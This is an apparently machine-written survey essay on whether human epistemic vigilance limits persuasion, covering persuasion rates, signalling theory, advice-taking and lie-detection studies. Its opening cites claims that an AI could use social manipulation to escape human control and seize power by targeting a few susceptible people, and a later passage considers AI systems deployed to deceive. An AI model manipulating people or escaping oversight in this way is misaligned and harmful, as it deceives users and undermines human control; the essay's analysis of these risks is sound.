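# Epistemic vigilance and minimal persuasion effects: is there a limit on how far people can be persuaded?

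## The question: does human resistance limit what a persuader can achieve?

Persuasion is the attempt to change what other people think or do by sending them messages. In *Persuasion*, a survey of field studies, the economists DellaVigna and Gentzkow (2010) count any message from a sender who has a potential interest in changing the receiver's behaviour. They include messages that carry no information but exclude payment and coercion. An advertisement, a sermon, a canvasser's talk on the doorstep and a chatbot's reply can all qualify. Psychologists, political scientists and economists have measured how well such messages work. Political scientists use the term "minimal effects" for the finding that campaigns and mass media usually change opinions or votes very little.

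People disagree about whether that finding would hold for a persuader far better than any human. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom listed "social manipulation" among six "superpowers" that could help an artificial intelligence take control of the world. According to *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group guide to that chapter, an AI would use this power to escape human control, win support and encourage the courses of action it wanted. Bostrom counts an ability as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of civilisation. This standard is relative and doesn't specify how far any listener would move. If skilled humans already achieve most of the persuasion that is possible, no system could meet it. So the claim assumes that persuasion can go well beyond what the best humans achieve. The guide also quotes the computer scientist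 Ernest Davis, who objected that a large gain in intelligence need not bring a correspondingly large gain in power.

On 25 October 2023, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote in a post reproduced in the University of Birmingham's *Super-persuasive AI* that he expected AI to reach "superhuman persuasion well before it is superhuman at general intelligence", which might lead to "very strange outcomes". In Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (2025), he told the economist Tyler Cowen that if the whole world talks to one model, it may end up convincing people of something without anyone, the model included, having intended it. Cowen, drawing on his experience as a professor, replied, "I find people pretty hard to persuade", and Altman said, "I hope you're right."

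Cowen's remark briefly states the other side of the dispute. The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier supports it with a theory that humans evolved to check what others tell them. If Mercier is right, listeners limit how far persuasion can go, and a far more intelligent speaker would be little more persuasive.

### Where a limit could lie

Three different things can hold a persuader back, and a small effect looks much the same whichever of them is responsible.

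A limit in the target is a cap on persuasion set by how the audience's minds work, and it applies whoever is persuading. For example, a father who watched his daughter eat the last biscuit will not believe her when she says a burglar took it, however cleverly she argues, because he already knows what happened.

A limit in the persuader comes from the persuader's own skill, knowledge, speed or effort. A car salesman who cannot answer a question about fuel consumption may lose a buyer who was open to the sale and would have bought from a better-informed colleague.

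The third kind, a limit in the channel, comes from attention, access and competing messages. A leaflet that a householder recycles unread can't persuade them, however good it is and however easily they might have been persuaded.

Researchers of persuasion already sort their findings along similar lines. The political scientist Druckman, whose framework tries to unify a fragmented field, distinguishes speakers, receivers, the medium, and settings such as competition and time. The split matters here because the three limits respond differently to a better persuader. Greater skill by definition removes a limit in the persuader, but it does nothing to a limit in the target. It may ease a limit in the channel, since a more interesting message may hold attention for longer, but much depends on access, which isn't a matter of eloquence. Altman's 2025 worry is largely about access. He told Cowen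 that a tenth of the world would use ChatGPT that week.

To tell limits in the persuader from resistance in the audience, an experimenter has to vary one and hold the other constant. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) varied the persuader while drawing audiences from the same pool and keeping the issues and text-chat format the same. Champion debaters took about 95 seconds to write a reply averaging 54 words, while the AI systems produced 294 words almost at once. When the researchers held an AI to human length and pace, its lead over the debaters disappeared. So at least part of what limited the debaters was how fast a person can write, which is a limit in the persuader.

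### A ceiling on what?

People who argue that persuasion has a ceiling can mean different limits. They may mean that one contact, such as a conversation, an advertisement or a speech, can move a person only so far. They may mean that little of the change lasts, or that only a small share of any audience will move. Or they may mean that there is a limit to what a person can be led to do. For example, many people will sign a petition for a stranger, but very few will hand over their savings.

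These can come apart. Suppose that each conversation adds 4 points to someone's agreement with a policy on a 0–100 scale, and that three quarters of any gain survives until the next conversation. After the second conversation the person stands 7 points above the starting position (4 new points and 3 left over), after the third 9.25, and the total creeps up towards 16 without ever reaching it. If only a quarter of each gain survives, the total stalls at about 5.3. The cap on one contact is 4 points in both cases. The cap on cumulative change differs threefold, and it depends on how often the persuader gets back in touch, which is a matter of the channel. (The sum also assumes that the tenth conversation works as well as the first, which is probably generous.)

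An average shift also doesn't show how many people moved or how far each of them moved. An average of 2 points on a 100-point scale could mean that everybody moved by 2 points, or that 98 people in a hundred did not move and the other two went from complete disagreement to complete agreement. These cases would matter very differently to an election campaign and to a fraudster.

### How researchers measure persuasion

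Studies in this literature almost always measure persuasion by comparing groups. Opinions drift, and people sometimes answer the same question differently the second time, so a before-and-after change proves little by itself. Experimenters therefore randomly assign people either to meet the persuader or to join a control group that does not, and the persuasive effect is the average difference between the two groups afterwards. Some control groups get nothing, while an active control group gets a similar experience without the persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues had their control participants chat with an AI about a neutral, non-political topic, so that the effect of having a conversation would not be counted as persuasion.

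Most studies report the effect in percentage points (pp), which can mean two different things. If 30% of a control group votes for a measure and 32% of the treated group does, the effect is 2 pp, a difference in the share of people who vote for it. Hackenburg and colleagues asked participants to rate their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, and the percentage points they report are distances on that scale. A shift of 8 pp on that scale does not mean that 8% of the participants changed sides.

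Other studies report effects in standard deviations. The standard deviation measures how widely people's answers spread around the average, and dividing the effect by it lets researchers compare results across questionnaires with different scales. A 5-point shift is 0.2 standard deviations if the standard deviation is 25 points, but 0.5 if people mostly agree and the standard deviation is 10 points. The same shift can therefore look large or small depending on how divided the audience was to begin with.

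It also matters whether researchers measure attitudes, which are what people report thinking, or behaviour, such as voting, buying or giving. Saying yes to a survey question takes almost no effort, so an effect on attitudes is weak evidence for an effect on behaviour. Partly for this reason, DellaVigna and Gentzkow keep mainly to outcomes in the field, and Hackenburg and colleagues ran a separate experiment on real donations to Save the Children. Many experimenters also ask their questions minutes after the message, when its effect is likely to be near its peak. Researchers can measure decay, the shrinking of the effect over the following days or months, only by going back to the same people. An effect of 10 pp on the day and 4 pp a month later has decayed by 60%.

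### The persuasion rate

Raw effects have another weakness: they mix up how well a message worked with how many people it reached. The persuasion rate, which DellaVigna and the economist Ethan Kaplan introduced in 2007, is an attempt to separate the two. It estimates the percentage of people who change their behaviour among those who receive a message and do not already agree with it. DellaVigna and Gentzkow write it as

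f = 100 × (yT − yC)/(eT − eC) × 1/(1 − y0)

where

- f is the persuasion rate, in per cent;
- yT and yC are the shares of the treatment group and the control group that adopt the behaviour;
- eT and eC are the shares of the two groups that receive the message;
- y0 is the share that would adopt the behaviour if nobody received the message.

The formula follows from a simple model. In any group, a share y0 would act without the message. The message reaches a share e of the group and persuades a fraction f of those it reaches who would not otherwise have acted. The share who act is then y0 + e × f × (1 − y0). Subtracting the control group's share from the treatment group's and solving for f gives the formula.

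Take a campaign after which 32% of the treatment group and 30% of the control group adopt the behaviour. The message reached 60% of the first group and, by leakage, 10% of the second, and y0 is 30%. Then f = 100 × 0.02/0.50 × 1/0.70, or about 5.7%. It may help to count heads. In every hundred people, the campaign reached 50 more in the treatment group than in the control group. Of those 50, about 15 would have acted anyway, which leaves 35 to win over, and the campaign won 2 of them. (Strictly, if a tenth of the control group saw the message, y0 must lie a little below the control group's 30%. Solving the model puts it at 29.6%, and the answer barely changes.)

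The correction can be large. DellaVigna and Gentzkow give the example of a mailing that raises turnout by one percentage point. If only 10% of the treatment group received the mailer, and 80% of those people would have voted anyway, the persuasion rate is 0.01/(0.1 × 0.2), or 50%. The effect on turnout would then be small mainly because few people received the mailer, not because voters resisted it. In a less extreme, real example, a clothing retailer sent some customers 17 catalogues over eight months and others 12. The extra catalogues raised the share of occasional customers who bought something from 33.9% to 36.7%, and the share of frequent customers from 66.8% to 69.1%. The raw effect was larger for occasional customers, but the persuasion rate was higher for frequent ones (6.9% against 4.2%) because far fewer of them were left to persuade. Both rates are lower bounds, since nobody recorded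 how many customers received and read the catalogues.

Dividing by eT − eC removes one limit in the channel, the failure to reach people, but not the effect of rival messages those people also hear. The resulting f still depends on both the target and the persuader. DellaVigna and Gentzkow warn that f will vary with the quality of the messages, the incentives of senders and the prior beliefs of receivers, and that it measures an average effect, not the effect of one more message. So a low f in past campaigns may reflect a resistant public or mediocre campaigning. The derivation also assumes that exposure is random and that f is constant, and *Identifying the Effect of Persuasion*, a later technical paper, shows that the usual measure often overstates the true causal rate. Persuasion rates from different studies can therefore be compared only roughly.

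### Three positions

Mercier holds that people's own resistance limits what a persuader can achieve. Introducing an interview with him, the careers organisation 80,000 Hours summarised his view that mass persuasion almost never produces big changes in public opinion and that people are, if anything, too hard to influence. If he is right, past failures of persuasion are a fair guide to how well a more intelligent persuader would do.

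Others think that persuaders could do much better than the best humans, so past failures mostly show the limits of past persuaders. The evidence that any improvement is possible is recent and mixed. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found insufficient evidence of an overall difference between AI and human persuaders, whereas Hackenburg and colleagues found frontier systems 4.6 percentage points more persuasive than elite debaters. A lead of a few points does not establish how much further persuaders could improve.

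The remaining view is that the size of the average effect is the wrong thing to ask about, because an average close to zero across a whole population would not protect against an AI seeking power. The essay *slightly super persuasion will do*, published on the forum LessWrong, argues that such an AI would need only a few susceptible or well-placed people, and could try many candidates and back whichever of them made progress.

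## The evolutionary case that people are hard to fool

Mercier's claim that people resist persuasion rests on an evolutionary argument that biologists first made about animals. In 1978 the biologists Richard Dawkins and John Krebs argued that natural selection favours behaviour that helps the animal performing it, so a signal, such as a bird's song or a dog's bared teeth, should serve the sender, who will often do best by manipulating the receiver. Earlier students of animal behaviour had tended to treat signals as cooperative exchanges that served both animals, or even the whole species. According to Searcy and Nowicki's *The Evolution of Animal Communication* (2005), Dawkins and Krebs thought that if animals shared any information at all, it was "likely to be false information".

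But selection acts on receivers too. If responding to a signal usually harms the receiver, animals that ignore it will leave more offspring, and after enough generations hardly any will respond. Sending the signal then brings no benefit, so it dies out. It also dies out if sending it usually harms the sender. So if a signal has lasted, both senders and receivers have probably benefited from it on average. Mercier, who credits the argument to Dawkins and a colleague, told 80,000 Hours that animals surrounded by useless or harmful signals would evolve to stop receiving them, much as cave-dwelling animals may lose their sight.

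Whether the sender can prove its message matters more than whether the two parties are friendly. Wild dogs hunt gazelles, yet they take notice when some gazelles "stot", or jump on the spot in view of them. Only a fit gazelle can do this, so stotting is good evidence that the dogs would fail to catch it. Both the dogs and the gazelle avoid a pointless chase.

A pregnant mother and her foetus have many interests in common, but communication between them breaks down. The foetus benefits from taking somewhat more of the mother's resources than is best for her to give, because she may have other children later. It has no reliable way to show how much it needs, since a foetus that needed less could send the same chemical signals. Mercier describes the result as a tug-of-war in which both produce vast quantities of hormones and the mother gives about as much as she would have given anyway.

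Noble (1999), in *Cooperation, Conflict and the Evolution of Communication*, tested this argument with formal models. In the simplest one, a sender knows something the receiver doesn't, such as whether there is food nearby, and decides whether to signal. The receiver knows only whether a signal came, and decides whether to respond. Signalling and responding both take effort. Signalling evolved only where it was in the interests of both. Noble notes that this prediction is trivial if the payoffs already include all gains and losses. The argument shows that something must make signals that last worth heeding, but it doesn't identify what that is. For the gazelle it is the difficulty of the jump. Human speech needs another explanation, because lying takes no more effort than telling the truth.

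### Cheap talk and the listener's filter

In *Epistemic Vigilance*, Sperber and colleagues (2010) focus mainly on listeners to explain how people benefit from communication even when their interests differ. A listener normally wants true and relevant information, while a speaker wants to produce some effect on the listener and will do best by choosing whichever message produces it, true or false. Two people's interests often overlap but rarely coincide exactly, yet people talk constantly and depend on others for much of what they know. Sperber and colleagues infer that people can adjust their trust well enough to benefit from communication on average, and that this ability evolved alongside communication. They call it epistemic vigilance, the mental mechanisms by which people check whether a message and its source deserve belief.

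People can be vigilant in this sense and still trust others a great deal. Sperber and colleagues compare it to walking down a crowded street. People don't worry about colliding with strangers, but they loosely monitor everyone's path, mostly without noticing, and pay closer attention when somebody lurches towards them.

Suppose that a listener gains 1 from believing an honest message, loses 3 from believing a dishonest one, and gets nothing from a message they reject. If 60% of messages are honest, a listener who believes everything gains an average of 0.6 per message from the honest ones and loses 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 to the dishonest ones. That is a net loss of 0.6 per message, so the listener would do better to stop listening unless they could reject enough of the dishonest messages.

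If 60% of messages are honest, and believing a dishonest message does three times as much harm as believing an honest one does good, a listener can still benefit from listening with a filter that accepts 95% of honest messages and 40% of dishonest ones. The average gain per message is 0.6 × 0.95 = 0.57 and the average loss is 0.4 × 0.4 × 3 = 0.48, which leaves a net gain of 0.09.

This filter lets through two lies in every five, and about 22% of the messages the listener believes are dishonest. Selection would still favour it over believing everything or believing nothing. Biologists apply a similar standard to animal signals. Searcy and Nowicki explain that a signal counts as "honest on average" if receivers do better by assessing it than by ignoring it. A female frog may gain from judging a male's size by the pitch of his croak, even though pitch is often a rather poor guide to size. By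 the same standard, the survival of human communication shows that people are hard enough to fool that they benefit from listening, which is compatible with a good deal of successful deception.

### What people check

Mercier later renamed these mechanisms "open vigilance", the term he uses in his book *Not Born Yesterday* (2020). He told 80,000 Hours that the concept was the same and that the new name stressed its purpose. People start with what they can see and work out for themselves, and checking what others say lets them safely accept more.

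One check listeners make is whether a claim is plausible. To understand a sentence, they have to recall some of what they already know about its subject, which may reveal a clash. Sperber and colleagues argue that a rough check therefore takes little extra effort. How listeners respond to a clash depends on how far they trust the speaker and how sure they are of their own belief. If a drunk in the street reports a white elephant round the corner, most people will dismiss it. If a man you took to be in his early twenties says that he is 29, you will believe him. The choice is harder when a trusted speaker contradicts a belief you hold with some confidence. If you think Gil is a doctor and Lucy, whom you trust, tells you that he is 22, you have to doubt either Lucy or Gil's profession, since almost nobody qualifies that young.

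Listeners who won't take a claim on trust may still be persuaded by a good argument. Sperber and colleagues imagine Barbara, who thinks that her friend Steve has a new girlfriend, talking to Andy, who has just said that he doubts it. Barbara remarks that Steve has been visiting New York a lot lately. Andy doesn't have to trust her judgement of Steve's love life. He only has to accept that the visits happened, which he may have noticed himself, and consider what they suggest. Sperber and Mercier think that reasoning evolved mainly for exchanges like this one, so that speakers could convince vigilant listeners and listeners could tell good arguments from bad. They say this would explain why people look so single-mindedly for reasons to support their own side, since a speaker needs arguments for a claim and can leave the listener to look for its faults.

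People also judge the source. A reliable informant needs the competence to know the facts and enough goodwill to share them honestly. Both can vary with the subject and the occasion. Sperber and colleagues give the example of Joan, whom you can generally trust on Japanese prints, but less so when she is selling one. Judging every speaker afresh on every topic would be a lot of work, so people often rely on a general impression of someone's trustworthiness, which they may form from a glance at a face.

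These checks make people hard to fool, but not necessarily hard to persuade. Mercier told 80,000 Hours that strong arguments can produce the most dramatic changes of mind, as when people give up a confident wrong answer to a logic puzzle after seeing why it is wrong. In *People Are Less Gullible Than You Think*, published in Reason, he writes that changing people's minds against their existing views takes "long-established, carefully maintained trust, clearly demonstrated expertise, and sound arguments". Persuaders can have more or less of each, so someone with more knowledge, better arguments and a longer record of being right should get further with a vigilant audience. On this theory, the audience's resistance is firmest against persuaders with nothing sound to offer. For other persuaders, at least part of the limit depends on their own trustworthiness, expertise and arguments.

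Vigilance is also less effective when a persuader avoids falsehoods. In the worked example, messages are either honest or dishonest, but much advertising and campaigning consists of true statements chosen for their effect. Listeners who check each statement will find nothing wrong, so their remaining protection is to ask what the speaker has left out and why.

### Why Mercier rejects the arms race

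Dawkins and Krebs thought receivers could still be manipulated. Where the interests of the two parties conflict, they expected senders to become better manipulators and receivers to become more resistant, each driving the other on. In an encyclopedia article on honest signals, Hurd describes this as hypnotic signals evolving alongside ever greater "sales resistance". Dawkins and Krebs also explained that paying attention is risky, because an animal that learns to predict others from their behaviour, as a dog does when it flees from bared teeth, can be exploited by a rival that bares its teeth with no intention of biting. Krebs and Dawkins (1984), in *Animal signals*, wrote that such attentiveness gives the manipulator "a key with which he can unlock the other's nervous system".

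Human evolution could be described in the same way, as a contest like the one between computer viruses and security software. On this account, people started out gullible and then added defences, with the most sophisticated coming last. Anything that disables the newest defences, such as exhaustion, distraction or indoctrination, should then make people gullible again.

Mercier thinks the arms-race story has the wrong starting point. In an arms race both sides escalate and the balance between them stays much the same, but humans have come to accept far more information from one another than any other ape does. Human babies understand pointing shortly after their first birthday, while adult chimpanzees usually ignore it. If the common ancestor of humans and chimpanzees communicated more like a chimpanzee, it accepted very little information from others.

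In Reason, Mercier prefers a comparison with diet. Koalas eat only eucalyptus leaves, and will refuse a leaf that lies on a flat surface instead of hanging from a branch. Rats and humans need more than 30 nutrients, and no single food they eat supplies them all, so they will try almost anything that looks edible. Because this exposes them to poisons, they also watch much more carefully for foods that make them ill. Mercier argues that openness to information and vigilance about it evolved together in the same way. On this view, if something disrupts the more sophisticated mechanisms, people fall back on a "conservative core" and become more stubborn.

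He expects something similar when people's vigilance is intact but the usual cues are missing. He told 80,000 Hours that people mostly change their minds when they should in conversation with friends, family and colleagues. When they face a stream of messages whose origin they can't trace and whose senders they can't question, they sensibly ignore most of what they disagree with. This would help explain why leaflets and broadcast advertisements achieve so little. It also suggests that a persuader who can answer questions and respond to objections, as a chatbot can, might persuade more people, because the listener gets back some of the missing cues.

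Mercier's evidence that overwhelmed people do not become gullible includes the case of American soldiers captured by communist forces in the Korean War. Their captors mistreated them and tried to convert them, but only 23 of about 4,400 chose to go to China when the war ended. Mercier doubts that even these 23 were genuine converts, since men who had collaborated in the camps had reason to fear a court martial at home. The case is evidence against the idea that exhaustion and fear make people gullible. It is weaker evidence for his prediction that they make people more stubborn than usual, because nobody tried the same doctrine on a matched group of rested soldiers.

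The chimpanzee comparison also has a gap, because an animal that doesn't understand a message isn't resisting it. Sperber and colleagues make this point about monkeys that ignore alarm calls from an individual with a record of false alarms. The monkeys may simply treat the call as noise rather than weigh it and reject it. If early humans took in little because they understood little, we can't infer anything from their closed minds about a tired modern person, who understands the salesman perfectly well. Mercier may still be right that such people turn stubborn, but we need experiments on distracted and tired people to establish that.

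### Whether speakers or listeners keep talk reliable

The philosopher Kourken Michaelian accepts that people can generally rely on what others tell them, but he attributes this mostly to speakers. In *The Evolution of Testimony* (2013) he distinguishes two versions of the argument for vigilance. In the strong version, lies are so common that communication would collapse if listeners believed everything. In the weaker version, listeners would still benefit from believing everything, but they do better by screening out some of the lies.

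The following table uses the payoffs and filter from the worked example but varies the share of honest messages. It shows the listener's average gain per message. A listener who ignores every message always gains 0.

| Honest messages | Believe everything | Use the filter |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | −0.60 | 0.09 |
| 75% | 0.00 | 0.41 |
| 95% | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| 99% | 0.96 | 0.93 |

When 60% of messages are honest, the listener needs the filter. At 95%, the filter adds about 0.04, so it is worth having only if the time and effort of checking are worth less than that. At 99%, the filter leaves the listener worse off even if checking takes no time or effort, because the listener loses more by rejecting honest messages than they gain by rejecting lies.

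Michaelian thinks that real life is near the bottom of this table. The few studies of lying outside the laboratory suggest that most people lie infrequently and a few lie a great deal, though he admits that this evidence is too limited to be conclusive. He also argues that because adults can barely tell lies from truths by watching the speaker, and communication has survived anyway, something other than listeners' ability to spot lies must keep them rare.

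His reason is that lying has drawbacks for the liar. Liars who are found out lose their reputation, and people who have absorbed a norm against lying feel bad when they break it. Lying is also mentally demanding, because the liar has to invent a story, keep it coherent, hold back the truth and watch the listener's reaction. He concludes that listeners can believe people by default and look more closely only when something is odd, such as sudden extreme nervousness.

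Defenders of vigilance can reply that lies may be rare partly because listeners check. Sperber and colleagues similarly argue that speakers have fewer opportunities to profit from dishonesty when their audience is vigilant. Michaelian's figures on lie detection weaken this reply only if vigilance means spotting a lie as it is told. His own argument relies on the idea that lying damages a speaker's reputation, which requires listeners to discover lies later, remember who told them and treat that person differently. He counts this as ordinary sensitivity to evidence and reserves the word "vigilance" for detection on the spot, so part of the disagreement is about what to call the listener's contribution. He also sets aside whether people can spot incompetent speakers, and he grants that comparing a claim with existing beliefs may catch some lies, though he thinks the effort makes this rare.

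Where the protection comes from matters a great deal when the speaker is an AI system that a fraudster has set up to deceive people. The deterrents that Michaelian lists apply to humans who live among the people they talk to, and few of them apply to such a system. It can write long, fluent answers in almost no time, as the debating experiments of Hackenburg and colleagues showed, and it has no neighbours to shun it. A company may suffer if the public catches its product lying, but an anonymous operator can start again under another name. If Michaelian is right, much of what normally keeps people from being deceived would not work against such a system. More of it would work if Sperber and colleagues are right, because listeners would do their own checking.

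### Rare senders and new ones

The evolutionary argument is about what our ancestors gained on average from all the messages they received, so it allows for some kinds of sender who leave receivers worse off. For example, the listener with the filter might now get one message in a hundred from a new kind of sender, whose messages are all dishonest and get past the filter nine times in ten. The listener loses an average of 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 on each of these messages, but still gains 0.99 × 0.09 − 0.01 × 2.7, or about 0.06, per message overall. Selection would therefore not remove the filter, and the new senders would keep succeeding nine times in ten.

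Dawkins and Krebs argue in *Arms races between and within species* (1979) that the side under stronger selection can out-evolve the other. They apply this idea to birds that lay their eggs in other birds' nests, such as cuckoos. Every cuckoo depends on fooling a host, while many hosts may never meet a cuckoo, so the pressure on cuckoos to deceive is greater than the pressure on hosts to notice.

Enquist, Arak and colleagues (2002) raise a more general doubt about signalling theory. They reviewed game-theoretic models of behaviour and concluded that the models' stable outcomes disappear under more realistic assumptions, leaving exploitative strategies dominant. They regard the strategies we observe as stages in a continuing evolutionary race, and think this is equally relevant to human interactions. If so, that people listen today doesn't prove they have reached a stable, safe arrangement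 with everyone who talks to them.

If a new kind of sender became common enough that the filter passed more than 47.5% of all dishonest messages, with the other numbers unchanged, listening would again do more harm than good. Selection would take many generations to respond, but people can learn much faster. Someone who has had several fraudulent calls may stop answering unknown numbers altogether. This protects them from fraud but also makes them miss a call from the hospital, which is the kind of stubbornness Mercier describes.

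Human deceivers can sometimes exploit the shortcuts people use instead of defeating the checks. Mercier once gave twenty euros to a respectable-looking stranger who said he was a hospital doctor, had lost his wallet and needed a taxi. The man handed over a business card and promised his secretary would return the money. Traditions of Conflict's *Book Review* of *Not Born Yesterday* gives Mercier's explanation that once he had accepted the man was a doctor, trusting him with the money followed naturally, and that it is awkward to call someone a fraud to their face. The reviewer takes this as a sign that deception is more common than Mercier allows, because every society has conventions that people hesitate to question and others are ready to abuse.

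The same review suggests that vigilance may have led to more elaborate deception. It cites the anthropologist Manvir Singh, who argues that shamans compete to convince observers that they can influence uncontrollable events such as illness, and that this competition makes their performances more dramatic. On this view, a sceptical audience is harder to deceive, but a sufficiently skilled performer can still succeed, so the limit on persuasion depends partly on the persuader's skill.

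### The mismatch objection

Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Mercier for 80,000 Hours, raised the objection that people's defences against deception evolved for conditions that no longer hold. Ancestral humans mostly heard from people they knew and would meet again. Modern people receive thousands of claims from strangers, some of whom have spent a great deal of money finding out what works. Biologists call this kind of problem evolutionary mismatch. Wiblin gave the example of food instincts, which led our ancestors to a healthy diet but now operate among cheese-flavoured snacks that thousands of food scientists have worked on.

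Mercier agreed that the environment had changed, but the diet example made him think the damage was modest. People in rich countries can get almost unlimited calories for little money, yet he said most overweight people exceed their calorie target by only something like 10%. He thinks information works similarly. People sometimes accept falsehoods, but they do better than one might expect given the volume of bad material around them.

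However, Mercier's comparison with eating can also support the opposite view. Eating a tenth too much is a small error on any one day, but people who repeat it become overweight. Whether small errors of belief build up in the same way depends on how much of each one remains when the next occurs, which the comparison doesn't cover. Food manufacturers also found ways to make people eat more than they had when food was plainer, which gives little reason to think that evolved defences set a fixed limit.

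Mercier's other reply is that the modern environment mainly leads people to reject good information, which he considers a bigger problem than accepting bad information. People who refuse vaccines or believe that an election was stolen have usually heard the accurate version and turned it down. This fits his prediction about missing cues, but such people have also accepted another claim in its place. Traditions of Conflict objects that people may resist messages that clash with their views but are credulous about messages that fit them, which a deceiver can exploit. According to the philosophical paper *Belief*, vigilance is a real part of how people come to believe things, but other mechanisms work alongside it and leave room for "remarkable gullibility".

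Sperber and colleagues conceded in 2010 that vigilance has limits. They thought it works mainly on what people hear face to face, where contradictions between speakers are easy to notice. In a large population, someone may hear a claim from ten acquaintances and treat them as independent witnesses, when all ten got it from one source. Reputations spread in the same way, and a guru's may grow until followers accept sayings they would reject from anyone else. They wrote that the mechanisms of vigilance are "not geared to filtering information transmitted on such a large scale". They looked to institutions such as courts, professional certification and scientific peer review to do some of the filtering that individuals cannot.

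## Laboratory evidence on whom and what people believe

Experiments in which children choose between puppets, students guess dates and adults solve logic puzzles have mostly found that people check what others tell them. But in experiments on lying, memory and repetition, people seem much more credulous. A theory of what limits persuasion has to explain both sets of results.

### Children choosing whom to believe

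Mascaro and Sperber (2009), in *The moral, epistemic, and mindreading components of children's vigilance towards deception*, ran three studies with children aged three to five. In the first, even three-year-olds preferred to believe a puppet introduced as kind over one introduced as mean. In the second, the experimenter warned the children that a puppet was a "big liar" who always told lies. The three-year-olds tended to believe it anyway, while children of four and over worked out that the opposite of what it said was true. In the third, the children heard only that the puppet was mean and didn't want them to find a sweet, so they had to infer that it would mislead them about the hiding place. This ability appeared at about four and kept improving until about six.

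Children also take account of accuracy. In a 2004 experiment by Fabrice Clément and colleagues, one puppet always gave the right answer and another gave strange ones. Four- and five-year-olds tended to believe the accurate puppet, but when it contradicted something they had seen for themselves, they believed what they had seen.

Michaelian points out that in all these studies the children either heard in advance who was unreliable or could easily find out. The studies show that children use such information sensibly, but not whether they could spot a liar without it. Mascaro, Morin and Sperber (2017) suggest in *Optimistic expectations about communication explain children's difficulties in hiding, lying, and mistrusting liars* that preschoolers often overlook deception because they take a trusting stance that helps them communicate. So two of the theory's proponents think young children start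 out trusting and become wary of lies later.

### Moving part of the way towards an adviser

With adults, researchers can put a number on how much weight people give to someone else's opinion. Yaniv (2004), in *Receiving Other People's Advice*, asked 30 students for the dates of 15 historical events from the past 300 years. He then showed them each question again, together with their own answer and one drawn at random from the answers of 50 earlier respondents, and let them revise. They earned a small bonus for every final answer that was more accurate than average, so they had a reason to use the advice well. Yaniv calculated

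weight of advice = |f − i| / |a − i|

where i is the initial estimate, a is the advice and f is the final estimate. A weight of 0 means that the person ignored the advice, and 1 means that they adopted it completely.

Students gave the advice an average weight of 0.27, and 28 of the 30 gave it less than half the weight on average. For example, one question asked when the Suez Canal opened. At the average weight, someone who first guessed 1905 and then saw an adviser's guess of 1830 would settle on about 1885. Averaging the two guesses would give 1867 or 1868, close to the true date of 1869. Across Yaniv's studies, taking advice made people more accurate, but they would have gained more by giving it more weight. The students who knew most gave advice the least weight, and people gave less weight to advice that was far from their first guess.

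The pattern has held up in much larger samples. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) pooled 129 datasets with 17,296 participants. People moved 32% of the way towards the advice when the adviser's description suggested a poor source, 37% when it was neutral and 48% when it suggested a good one. Age, gender and how individualist the country was made no difference.

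Yaniv thinks people discount advice because they know the reasons for their own opinion but not the adviser's. Cognition and Culture's *Decision-making for a social world* gives an evolutionary explanation, which is that your own mind works for your benefit, while other people may be trying to mislead you. On this account, discounting advice costs people a few shekels in the laboratory but protects them outside it, where some advisers have something to sell. Both explanations may be right, and these experiments can't easily separate them because the advisers were mostly anonymous and had no visible motive to deceive.

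These figures don't suggest a very strong defence, though. People who had reason to think an adviser was poor still moved almost a third of the way towards the adviser's number, which came with no argument.

### Changing your mind after a good argument

Argument can do much more, at least where an answer is provably right. Trouche, Sander and Mercier (2014), in *Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups*, gave 42 students in Paris three short puzzles. One asked how much a ball costs if a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. Most people first think of 10 cents, but the answer is 5 cents. After answering, each student read an argument that another student had given. Students with a wrong answer read an argument for the right one in 40 cases, and switched in 18 of them (45%). Students with the right answer read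 an argument for a wrong one in 35 cases, and none switched.

A second experiment used a harder puzzle. Paul is looking at Linda, and Linda is looking at Patrick. Paul is married and Patrick is not. Is a married person looking at an unmarried one? The answer is yes, because if Linda is married, she is looking at the unmarried Patrick, and if she isn't, the married Paul is looking at her. Most people say it's impossible to tell, because they don't know whether Linda is married. Of 166 people who gave this wrong answer, 65 (39%) changed their minds after reading one short argument, and nearly all of them could then explain why. None of the 19 who had solved the puzzle gave up the right answer.

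People's confidence in their wrong answers made little difference to whether they changed them. Among those who had answered wrongly, 42% of the more confident half switched, compared with 36% of the less confident half, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The researchers also altered the puzzle so that the same argument no longer worked, and it then persuaded only one of the 26 people who had the right answer. So people were responding to the argument's logic, not to how it sounded.

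Even so, about half of those who were wrong stayed wrong. Trouche and colleagues suggest that this was partly because readers can't get answers to their objections from a printed argument, and their next experiment supports this. Students in Switzerland tried the marriage puzzle alone and then discussed it in groups of three to five. All 11 groups with at least one member who had solved it adopted the right answer, and in five of these a single student won over others who had all agreed on the wrong one. The share of students with the right answer rose from 22% to 63%, though not all of them had understood it, since only 39% could solve two similar puzzles alone afterwards. Much of the resistance to the printed argument therefore came from the lack of discussion rather than from a fixed limit on how far readers could be persuaded.

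Claidière, Trouche and Mercier, in *Argumentation and the Diffusion of Counter-Intuitive Beliefs*, found something similar in larger groups. A counterintuitive correct answer spread when people could argue about it, but little or not at all when they could only show each other their answers.

Puzzles are a favourable case for persuasion by argument, because anyone who follows the reasoning can see that it is correct. Most political and moral questions have no such proof. The experiments show that people can drop a confident belief within minutes if the argument is good enough, but they cannot show how often a very skilled persuader could find one as good about taxation or immigration.

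### Spotting a lie

People do much worse at judging whether a speaker is honest. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined 206 reports covering 24,483 judges. In a typical study, about 40 people with no training or equipment each watched 16 strangers make a statement lasting a little under a minute. Half of the statements were lies. On average the judges got 54% right, where guessing would have given 50%. They recognised 61% of the truths but only 47% of the lies.

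One reason is that liars show few signs of lying. Levine (2018) notes that people everywhere believe liars avoid eye contact. Michaelian reports a review by the psychologist Aldert Vrij of 46 studies, of which five found that liars looked away more often, six found that truth-tellers did, and 35 found no relationship.

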